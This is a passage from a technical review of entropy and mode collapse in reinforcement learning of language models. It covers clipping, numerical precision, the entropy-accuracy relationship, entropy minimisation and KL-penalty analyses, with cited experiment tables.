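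The effect also depends on the update rule. Cui and colleagues analyse a second method, natural policy gradient, which changes each logit by $\eta A(a)$ without the probability factor. The logits of A and B would then both rise by 0.05η, so their probabilities would keep their ratio of 2.8 to 1. This contradicts the claim by Sinha and colleagues that collapse happens whatever the optimisation algorithm, at least for equally rewarded outcomes. Still, nothing in the objective would restore B after an unlucky run of samples, and developers rarely use natural policy gradient on language models because it requires a lot of computation.

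In a simple grid experiment by Sinha and colleagues, an agent could finish at either of two points with the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. The agent trained with GRPO reached both points early in training, but ended up choosing the one with more paths almost every time, even though the objective included a term that encouraged entropy. A solution method that a language model can express in many ways may have a similar initial advantage over one with few possible wordings.

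Another experiment trained a language model, Gemma-3 4B, on puzzles with a complete list of valid answers. After GRPO, the model's samples covered 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the three-dimensional structures and 10% of the Boolean expressions. Dividing each reward by the answer's frequency in its group, which cancels the probability factor, raised coverage to 44%, 90% and 61%. This is good evidence that the factor matters in real training. But the comparison has no figure for the model before RL, so it doesn't show how much variety GRPO removed.

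### Repeated updates on the same rollouts

The derivation assumes training is on-policy, but PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of rollouts. The later updates reuse advantages estimated for an older version of the policy, so the policy can change a lot before new samples show whether it should have.

Petrenko and colleagues compared RLOO, run strictly on-policy, with GRPO on Qwen-3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The tasks came from AppWorld, where a model operates simulated apps by writing code, and from the AIME mathematics competition. RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group, and here it made one large update per batch. GRPO went through each batch twice in minibatches. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy, while those trained with RLOO lost considerably less.

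The contrast is weaker at the checkpoints with the best scores, which Petrenko and colleagues report separately:

| Model and task | Entropy change, GRPO | Entropy change, RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, AppWorld | −64% | +4% |
| 32B, AppWorld | −57% | −36% |
| 8B, AIME | −47% | −29% |
| 32B, AIME | +40% | +28% |

GRPO also divides advantages by the standard deviation, but this probably didn't cause the larger falls in entropy. LOOP, a variant without the division, still lost 53% and 60% of its entropy on AppWorld at the two model sizes. The remaining possible causes are the reused rollouts, the clipping and the larger number of gradient steps, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

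When Petrenko and colleagues trained an older model, Qwen 2.5 32B, on AppWorld, the order reversed, and entropy collapsed quickly under RLOO but not under LOOP or GRPO. That model could already solve close to 40% of the standard test tasks before RL, whereas the Qwen-3 models solved under 10%. A policy that starts out well matched to the task should have a strongly positive covariance, which might explain why entropy fell under RLOO but doesn't explain why it stayed higher under GRPO. Petrenko and colleagues conclude that the base model has a major influence whichever algorithm is used.

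### Clipping at the upper and lower bounds

Clipping at the lower bound raises entropy, while clipping at the upper bound, or "clip-high", lowers it (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*). DAPO's similarly named "clip-higher" is consistent with this finding, because it raises the upper bound so that fewer tokens reach it, which keeps entropy higher.

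At most positions, a language model gives one token nearly all the probability. A token with probability 0.95 can never reach the upper clipping bound, a ratio of 1.2 between its new and old probabilities, because its new probability would have to exceed 1. To reach the lower bound of 0.8, it would have to fall to 0.76. Clipping therefore acts mostly on rare tokens. It stops them from becoming more common once they reach the upper bound with a positive advantage, and from becoming rarer once they reach the lower bound with a negative one.

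Park and colleagues isolated the effects of clipping by giving random rewards. This made the advantages independent of what the policy wrote, so the covariance term averaged to zero. With the usual symmetric clipping bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, because the upper bound had the stronger effect. Entropy stayed roughly constant in a model with freshly initialised weights, which spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. A fall in entropy therefore doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the rewards.

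With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the formal proof applies only where one token has a probability of at least about 0.987. In a Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct run on GSM8K, 63% of positions had a token above 0.99 before training, and 86% did after 360 steps. The proof therefore covers most positions, and more of them as entropy falls.

The proof also assumes simple gradient steps, whereas developers normally use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each step using past gradients. Park and colleagues tested this case with real rewards. They gave Qwen2.5-3B one update, copied the model and the optimiser's state, and then made the second update with neither kind of clipping, with each alone, and with both. Adding clipping at the lower bound raised entropy by 0.0005–0.0006 nats, and adding it at the upper bound lowered entropy by 0.0015–0.0016 nats. These are the effects of a single update, and a training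 run may contain thousands.

Clipping isn't the whole cause of the fall in entropy. When Park and colleagues removed the upper clipping bound and kept the lower one, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell under real ones. Cui and colleagues checked their formula on a run without clipping, and entropy fell throughout that run.

Clipping at both bounds limits how fast entropy can change. Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every token's ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, one batch can't change the entropy at a position by more than 20%. Real policies can exceed this limit because clipping removes the gradient from a token whose ratio has passed a bound, but doesn't keep the ratio within the bounds. The limit also does little to prevent collapse over a long run, because ten successive falls of 20% would remove 89% of the entropy.

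### Rounding that biases the clip

Petrenko and colleagues trace part of the problem to number formats. Much training software uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In one common setup, the software rounds log-probabilities to bfloat16 before computing the ratio $\rho$ used for clipping.

The rounding errors in the logarithms are as likely to be positive as negative, but they bias the ratio upward because it is the exponential of a difference between two logarithms. For example, errors of +0.05 and −0.05 multiply the ratio by 1.051 and 0.951, which average slightly more than 1. Tokens whose probability is rising therefore hit the upper bound too early, and tokens whose probability is falling hit the lower bound too late. Both effects lower entropy, and the first works against DAPO's higher upper bound.

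The formula in the proof gives an average bias of only about 0.03% for a token with a log-probability near −10, although the error in a single ratio can reach about 6%. Rounding changed the clipping decision for fewer than 0.1% of tokens in a DAPO run. Yet when Petrenko and colleagues stopped the rounding and also trained in float16, a more precise 16-bit format, DAPO's entropy on AppWorld with the 8B model rose rapidly instead of collapsing.

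Float16 also narrows the slight gap between the probabilities that the rollout software and the training software compute for the same text, so it is hard to say how much of that reversal came from the clip. By comparison, rounding the log-probabilities made no measurable difference to RLOO, which doesn't rely on clipping. Petrenko and colleagues suggest that some published cases of entropy collapse may be artefacts of numerical precision. Comparisons between algorithms are harder to trust when papers don't report these settings.

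### From one small step to a whole training run

The covariance formula is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate only for small steps. In the example where only A is correct, it predicts a fall of 0.089 nats at η = 1, and the exact fall is 0.096. At η = 10 it predicts a fall of 0.89 nats, which is more than the policy's starting entropy of 0.75 nats. Over a real run, the probabilities and advantages change after every update, so a calculation from their starting values can't give the final entropy.

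The simple version is also tabular: it assumes that each token in each context has a logit of its own, which training can change without affecting any other. Real models use the same weights everywhere. Petrenko and colleagues allow for this in their general result,

$$\Delta h \approx -\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{a,a'\sim\pi}\big[A(a)\,L(a')\,u(a)^{\top}u(a')\big],$$

where $L(a')$ is the log-probability of $a'$ minus its average, and $u(a)$ is the gradient of $\log\pi(a)$ with respect to all the weights. The product $u(a)^{\top}u(a')$ measures how far a push on one token also moves another. The simple formula follows if different tokens don't affect each other at all and every gradient is about equally long. Neither condition is realistic for a large network. Even the general result covers an update from one context only, whereas a real batch updates the same weights from many thousands of contexts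 at once.

Both formulas also describe the entropy at a fixed position, but training systems log an average over the positions the policy reaches, and an update changes which positions those are. For instance, if a policy stops writing speculative asides, the uncertain positions in them drop out of the average, so the logged entropy can fall even if the policy is as uncertain as before everywhere else.

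## Does falling entropy cap what training can achieve?

Low entropy suggests that RL may soon stop improving a model, but it doesn't prove that the model has reached a ceiling. The argument for a ceiling comes from Cui and colleagues, who found that accuracy follows a predictable curve as entropy falls, and the curve ends when entropy reaches zero. But later experiments raised accuracy without lowering entropy, or reached nearly the same accuracy at very different entropies. Very low entropy seems to harm pass@k and the reliability of the model's confidence more than the accuracy of a single answer.

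### A law linking entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues applied RL directly to 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code tasks. They used no KL penalty and skipped prompts on which every rollout succeeded or every rollout failed. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so the last two thirds of training added little.

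A simple formula fitted the runs closely:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is accuracy on test problems, $H$ is the average token entropy on training prompts, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each run. At zero entropy $e^H$ equals 1, so the predicted ceiling is $b - a$. With made-up values of 40 points for $a$ and 80 for $b$, accuracy would be 14% at 0.5 nats, 36% at 0.1 nats and 40% at zero. A policy whose entropy had fallen to 0.1 nats could gain only four more points, however long it trained.

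Three RL algorithms gave the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B, so Cui and colleagues treat $a$ and $b$ as properties of the model and its training data. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both constants changed smoothly with model size. When they fitted the formula to only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, it predicted final accuracy with a typical error of 0.5 points on mathematics and 1.9 on code.

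There was less left to predict than this suggests, because those 36 steps were about 15% of the run, and the average model in the larger experiment had made three quarters of its gain by the 8% mark. A close fit also doesn't show that falling entropy causes the gain, or that running out of entropy ends it. Entropy and performance both change fast at first and then level off, and any two quantities that do so will trace a smooth curve when plotted against each other. Cui and colleagues caution that the law may not be universal, because studies with other starting models or off-policy data found different patterns.

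Later experiments in the same paper got past the plateau with two modified objectives, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which limit the few token updates that lower entropy most. On Qwen2.5-32B, average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks was 45.8% with GRPO, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. The gains at 7 billion parameters were about two points. When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was still more than ten times higher. The ceiling therefore applies to unmodified runs, and the same model may be able to learn much more from the same data.

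### What a fall in entropy contains

The split of sequence entropy that Yu and colleagues use to tell lost errors from lost methods is exact. A fixed verifier scores each response, so the response determines the reward, and the joint entropy of response and reward equals the entropy of the response alone. Expanding the joint entropy the other way, with the reward first and then the response given the reward, yields

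$$H(Y \mid x) = h(p) + p\,H(Y \mid x, \text{correct}) + (1-p)\,H(Y \mid x, \text{wrong}),$$

where $p$ is the chance of a correct response and $h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the uncertainty about whether the response will be correct.

Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time, with 100 nats of entropy among its correct responses and 200 among its wrong ones. Its sequence entropy is 0.7 + 50 + 100 = 150.7 nats, where the 0.7 comes from whether the response is correct. If training raises the success rate to 90% and changes nothing else, the total falls by about 40 nats, to 0.3 + 90 + 20 = 110.3, even though the policy keeps every way it had of solving the problem.

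Yu and colleagues call each strategy among the valid correct responses a mode. They calculate the effective number of modes the same way as for the geometry routes, and mode retention is that number divided by its value before RL. In the geometry example, the fall from 2.1 to 1.1 effective routes is a retention of 53%.

Token entropy is a weighted average of the token entropies of correct and wrong responses. Wrong responses had higher entropy in all 12 models that Yu and colleagues compared. Harder questions might have caused this, since they produce more of the wrong responses, so Yu and colleagues also compared responses to the same question, using only questions with at least eight responses of each kind. Wrong responses still had higher entropy in every model, although in two the difference was within the margin of error.

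This suggests another reason for the curve Cui and colleagues found. If wrong responses average 0.4 nats per token and correct ones 0.2, a rise in accuracy from 30% to 70% lowers the average from 0.34 to 0.26 nats, even if the entropy of each kind stays the same. In that case, entropy falls because accuracy rises, rather than accuracy rising because entropy falls. This effect alone can't bring the average below 0.2 nats, so it explains only part of a fall to near zero.

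*Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) concludes from the difference between correct and wrong responses that training should sustain entropy in successful rollouts and reduce it in failed ones.

### Six objectives at two model sizes

Yu and colleagues used six RL objectives to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same 8,000 problems. The table shows results for five of these objectives on the 7-billion-parameter model. EP-GRPO and GTPO are variants of GRPO. Accuracy is the average over five mathematics benchmarks, and pass@64 is for MATH500.

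| 7B model | Accuracy | pass@64 | Mode retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 19.5% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 31.7% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 33.4% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| KL-Cov | 35.7% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 31.0% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 31.4% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

Objectives that kept entropy higher did not consistently reach higher accuracy. GTPO's entropy fell close to zero early in training, yet its average accuracy roughly matched GRPO's at both model sizes. KL-Cov had the best average accuracy at 7 billion parameters. Clip-Cov had the best at 3 billion, where it finished with one of the lowest entropies.

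Some of this disorder is probably noise. Each objective had one run per model size, and two of the five benchmarks are AIME exams with 30 problems each, so one more correct answer raises the score on either exam by 3.3 points. The experiment is good evidence against a strict ordering, but it could easily miss a weak relationship.

Every trained model with a reported figure had lost some correct modes, with losses ranging from 0.1% to 16%. Models that kept more modes tended to have a higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across six runs at the smaller size and 1.0 across five at the larger. This is suggestive, but the runs are few, and a classifier that people had checked only on a sample judged which responses share a strategy. The training also used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Full training might remove more modes.

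The Clip-Cov run at 7 billion parameters is missing from the table because it broke down. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% and never recovered. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. When nearly all rollouts fail, most groups produce no gradient, and Yu and colleagues suspect that this made the failure self-reinforcing. A developer watching for this kind of failure would need to track response length and the spread of rewards as well as entropy.

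### Gains without a fall in entropy

A policy can improve without a lasting fall in entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* showed this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B by adding an entropy term to the objective and strengthening it whenever entropy dropped below its value before RL, 0.366 nats. Entropy dipped, then recovered and fluctuated around that value. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to 34%, while ordinary GRPO reached 31%.

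The same study trained the model in many other ways. The table gives a selection, with accuracy and pass@64 averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | not given | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| No tokens with negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
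| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Entropy held near its starting value | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Higher upper clipping bound | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| No tokens with positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Final entropy varies sixtyfold in this table, while accuracy varies by about three points. Pass@64 depends more clearly on entropy, at least at the bottom of the range. Across all the study's runs, the four that ended below 0.02 nats had a pass@64 of 71.3% or less, and every run that ended above 0.1 nats reached at least 72.0%. Above 0.1 nats, more entropy brought no consistent benefit.

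The relationship between entropy and accuracy also depends on the task. Although training used only mathematics, single-sample accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose as entropy fell (rank correlation −0.89). On the instruction-following test IFEval the correlation was +0.63, so lower entropy went with worse results. On the mathematics benchmarks it ranged from −0.15 to +0.42.

Entropy collapse also made the model overconfident, which accuracy scores don't measure. Before RL, the model generally gave its correct responses a higher probability per token than its wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. Adding a term that lowered entropy made the overconfidence worse, and adding one that raised entropy reduced it. A collapsed model's probabilities are therefore less useful for deciding which answers to double-check.

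### Entropy over the whole run

Entropy in the middle of training may matter more than entropy at the end, because a policy needs varied rollouts while it still has better strategies to discover. Petrenko and colleagues found signs of this. Training methods that kept entropy higher throughout reached higher test accuracy, whereas differences in entropy confined to the last steps barely affected it.

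Petrenko and colleagues measured cumulative entropy, the token entropy a policy has accumulated up to a given checkpoint. It correlated positively with test accuracy, more strongly on AppWorld than on AIME. They suggest this difference arose because the Qwen-3 models had already had so much AIME-style training that RL mostly sharpened existing solutions, while AppWorld required exploration.

Part of the correlation would appear whether or not entropy helps, because the running total of entropy can only grow during training and accuracy usually grows too. Comparisons between whole runs are more convincing. On AppWorld, algorithms whose entropy collapsed early did much worse than those that kept it steady, although the algorithms also differed in other ways.

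*HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reached a similar view by studying RL with very few training examples. Several methods kept entropy at a moderate level but still performed well below the paper's own method, which trains the model so that its entropy changes over time in a similar way to training on general data.

Early collapse also made further training less effective. Petrenko and colleagues took the best Qwen-3-8B checkpoints from AIME training and trained them on AppWorld, then reversed the order of the tasks. Policies first trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those first trained with DAPO or an entropy-preserving variant of GRPO did better on average over three seeds.

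### Training a model to be more certain

Several groups found in 2025 that training a model to lower its own entropy can improve it, which suggests that low entropy is not harmful in itself. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used negative entropy as the only reward and supplied no correct answers. Their Qwen-7B model matched or beat versions trained with GRPO and RLOO on 60,000 labelled examples.

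In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single unlabelled problem about the wind pressure on a sail. Ten steps of minimising token entropy raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 53.0% to 78.8%. This is close to a best case, because average scores differed by up to a factor of two between random seeds with identical settings, and Gao and colleagues favoured a training temperature that gave higher peaks. Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose only from 23.6% to 24.3%.

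A model can also score higher by learning the answer format that the grader requires. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, checked for this by training a second set of models with a reward for correct formatting alone. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 76.2% to 77.4% with the format reward and to 82.3% with the entropy reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 49.6% to 53.3% with the format reward and to 54.8% with the entropy reward, so formatting could account for most of its gain. For every benchmark except GSM8K, the models were trained on the test problems themselves, without the answers.

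The rest of the gain makes sense if the models' most common answers are usually right. Suppose a policy gives the correct answer to one problem 60% of the time. On a second problem, it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. If training made the policy always give its most common answer, its success rates on the two problems would become 100% and 0%. Average accuracy would rise from 45% to 50%, even though the policy could no longer solve the second problem.

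Such gains don't last. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, accuracy peaked at about step 10 and then declined while entropy kept falling. Applying the method to a model that had already been trained with RL lowered its average accuracy from 44.1% to 39.1%. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports the same rise and fall with several rewards based on a model's own confidence. It attributes the decline to overconfidence, citing a large drop in words that mark a change of direction in the reasoning. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports early success followed by collapse, but finds that training on small datasets prevents it.

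If training only made the model favour its most common answer to each problem, the result should be a plateau, so something else must cause the decline. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the decline to interactions between problems, in which updates push the answers to many problems in a shared direction. Removing that direction prevented collapse, and adding it back caused collapse.

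Raising entropy can improve the same kind of model. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses a run in which an entropy bonus, with no reward for correct answers, improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's results on MATH500 by 27.4%. Since raising and lowering entropy can both help, the direction of the change can't by itself explain the gains.

Random rewards give a similar result. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards unrelated to its answers. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy on MATH500 improved in some runs of each kind. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping, but then its gradients exploded and its performance dropped sharply.

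Chen and colleagues conclude that entropy has no fixed causal relationship with accuracy, and the effect of lowering it depends on how good the policy's most probable answers already are. When they trained the Qwen model on harder problems from past AIME exams, its accuracy fluctuated for 20 epochs without improving much. Two stronger models, trained with random rewards on the same problems, improved steadily in the early epochs.

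## Does a KL penalty keep the model varied?

A KL penalty can preserve variety that the reference model already has, but it doesn't make rare good answers as likely as common ones. At the low strengths developers often use, it may preserve little of that variety. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still include one, mainly to stop the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model. Many RLVR recipes, including Olmo 3's, leave it out.

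### The policy that the objective favours

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Writing out the average reward and the penalty as sums over responses, then combining them, gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

Now define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

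The right-hand side then equals $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. $Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy. It multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* compares this to updating a belief, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

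GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the solution to compare any two responses. $Z$ cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

In the geometry example, the reference model takes routes A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so A is 2.8 times as likely as B. If both earn a reward of 1, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio stays at 2.8 for every value of β, however weak the penalty.

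A small difference in reward can greatly change how likely A is relative to B. If A earns 1.0 and B earns 0.9, A becomes 7.6 times as likely as B at β = 0.1, and about 62,000 times as likely at β = 0.01. If B earns 1.0 and A earns 0.9, B becomes more likely than A once β falls below about 0.097. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore describe setting β as a choice between solutions with higher rewards and solutions that are more likely under the reference model.

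*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that no fixed penalty strength always prevents this concentration. If one strategy earns more than the others, the probability that the best policy gives it approaches 100% as the gap grows relative to β. In the example, the probability of A exceeds 99% once β falls below about 0.028.

The theorem assumes that each strategy is a single choice with a fixed reward, which may not hold under RLVR. Suppose the rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 are success rates, and each response earns either 1 or 0. If the policy can learn to avoid the failures within route B, the optimal ratio of A to B at small β is only 2.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 3.1 to 1. B nearly disappears only if the policy must choose between the routes without getting better at either.

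### Equal rewards

Without a penalty, all policies that write only correct answers score the same, and *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the gradient is zero at each of them. Among these policies, a KL penalty favours the one that keeps the reference model's proportions, which would be 74% for A and 26% for B if C is wrong.

But the tie-break is weak. The 74/26 policy has a KL divergence of 0.05 nats from the reference model, and a policy that always takes A has one of 0.36 nats. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a commonly used value, the policy that always takes A scores only 0.0003 less than the 74/26 policy, while a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Sinha and colleagues also argue that the penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning.

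GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave both answers full reward. Across several KL penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured.

They conclude that loss of diversity is a natural consequence of solving the RL problem correctly. That is convincing when rewards differ, but less so here, where they are equal. The best policy would have kept 1 and 2 in the base model's proportions, so any run that settled on 2 had moved away from the best policy. The drift described earlier, towards whatever the policy happens to sample more often, must have contributed.

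The same formula implies that pass@k shouldn't fall on a training prompt with 0-or-1 rewards, because the best policy makes every correct response at least as likely as it was under the reference model. If pass@k falls anyway, training hasn't reached the best policy for that prompt. One likely reason is that training on other prompts also changes the model's responses to this one, whereas the formula treats each prompt separately.

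To get a more varied target, GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks the good response $z$ that the reference model finds most likely, then gives every good response $y$ the reward

$$r(z) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big).$$

The second term exactly cancels the reference model's preference. At β = 0.1, route B's reward would be 0.10 higher than route A's, and the best policy would choose each route half the time. In the integer experiment, the model produced 1 and 2 about equally often in many of the runs with MARA.

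The results were less clear on open-ended chat. With Qwen3-1.7B, MARA with a forward KL penalty produced an average of 4.6 distinct kinds of response, against 3.9 for RLOO and 4.0 before training. Semantic diversity was about the same as for RLOO and lower than before training. MARA equalises the probabilities of individual responses rather than of methods, so a method with a thousand possible wordings would still get more probability than one with ten.

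### Reverse and forward KL

The usual penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is the reverse KL divergence. It averages over the policy's responses and most heavily penalizes those that are unlikely under the reference model. Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \| \pi)$, averages over the reference model's responses and penalizes the policy for giving them low probability.

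Many papers describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering". These descriptions come from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. If the target has two peaks and the fitted distribution is a single bell curve, minimising reverse KL tends to put the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL spreads it over both. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a distribution flexible enough to have two peaks can match the target under either divergence. A language model is very flexible, so reverse KL doesn't by itself force it to choose one answer.

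The two penalties do favour different policies. With forward KL, setting the derivative of the objective to zero under the constraint that probabilities sum to 1 gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number larger than the highest reward, chosen to make the sum come out right. Equal rewards still leave the reference model's ratios unchanged, so forward KL doesn't promote rare correct answers either. But the probability of a worse answer now falls in proportion to the reward gap instead of exponentially. The table shows how many times as likely A is as B when A earns 1.0, B earns 0.9 and C earns nothing.

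| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| 0.01 | 62,000 | 42 |
| 0.001 | 7.5 × 10⁴³ | 400 |

Both penalties concentrate the policy as β falls, as GX-Chen and colleagues argue. But at β = 0.01, forward KL still leaves B with a probability of about 2%, which is high enough for training to sample it.

The difference is larger for route C. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, the policy would take C in about 0.5% of responses under forward KL and about one in 420,000 under reverse KL, so training with reverse KL would almost never sample it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that KL penalties prevent mode collapse, because the best policy gives every action a non-zero probability. C meets that condition even under reverse KL, so a non-zero probability does not ensure that an action is sampled often enough to keep the model varied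 in practice.

The forward penalty keeps C, which fails on this problem, so the policy gives a wrong answer about once in 220 responses. This is worthwhile only if C is useful on other problems.

It can be unclear which KL divergence a training run used. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have estimated forward KL, though its developers intended reverse KL.

### Experiments with other divergences

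Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, compared penalties by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL queries. Before training, they sampled eight responses to each prompt. They put prompts with at least six correct responses into a "near-perfect" set and the rest into an exploration set.

The method runs RL without a penalty on the exploration set. On the near-perfect set, it uses no reward and trains the policy to stay close to the original model, using either forward KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares both distributions with their average. The forward KL version amounts to SFT on correct responses generated by the original model, so it acts as rehearsal.

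The models were trained on one SQL benchmark, Bird, and tested on Bird, a second SQL benchmark called Spider, and mathematics. The single answers below come from always choosing the most probable token. The mathematics column averages pass@k over six benchmarks, with $k$ between 8 and 64.

| Training | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, single answer | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
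|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0% | 69.0% | 71.1% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL with rehearsal | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen-Shannon with rehearsal | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

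DAPO is the fairest comparison for the reverse KL run because both used the same clipping bounds and sampling method. Adding the penalty raised pass@16 by about three points on Bird and four on Spider, but lowered the mathematics score by four. So reverse KL did preserve some variety in SQL, although Li, Zhou and colleagues say it narrows the policy.

Forward KL did no better than reverse KL on Bird's pass@16, but it did better on Spider and mathematics. Part of this advantage may come from how the prompts were split rather than from the divergence, because the forward KL run never applied RL to the prompts the model could already solve, whereas the reverse KL run applied it to all prompts. A clean test would use the same split with both penalties.

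None of the trained models in the table matched the original model's pass@16 on Bird or Spider. When Li, Zhou and colleagues applied both RL and rehearsal to every prompt, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, pass@16 rose to 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider. But single-answer accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%, lower than with plain GRPO.

The benefit also varied between models. After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an average pass@k of 68.0% with both DAPO and reverse KL, 70.4% with forward KL and 70.7% with Jensen-Shannon. Llama's average fell from 55.1% before training to 49.6% with reverse KL and 54.4% with forward KL.

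In another experiment, Li, Zhou and colleagues ran RL on a model they had built to write SQL solutions in five styles, then sampled 32 responses per question. With reverse KL, most responses were in one style, while forward KL preserved considerably more of the styles. They say this confirms that reverse KL forces a policy towards a single solution. The formula doesn't predict this if the styles earn equal rewards, so small differences in success rate or drift during training are better explanations.

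Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, propose DMPO, which trains the policy to match a target distribution built from its own rollouts. The target gives each rollout in a group a share proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the rollout's reward and a smaller $\alpha$ favours high rewards more strongly. DMPO calculates the policy's own distribution over the group from the average log-probability per token, so that long responses aren't penalised for their length. It then adds the squared difference between the two distributions to the GRPO loss. The paper describes this as an approximation of forward KL, and uses squared error because the forward KL gradient can explode when the policy gives a good rollout almost no probability.

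DMPO did better than GRPO on hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, where solutions were scored against those of a conventional solver. It scored 43.9% to GRPO's 40.1% on problems in text form, and 43.1% to 38.4% on problems shown as images. In separate training on mathematics, its average accuracy was 44.5%, compared with 42.5% for GRPO.

These scores measure the quality of solutions rather than their variety, and the main results don't include pass@k. DMPO's token entropy was lower than GRPO's, which Li, Li and colleagues interpret as confident reasoning. The target also covers only the rollouts in the current group, so it doesn't help bring back methods that the policy has stopped sampling.

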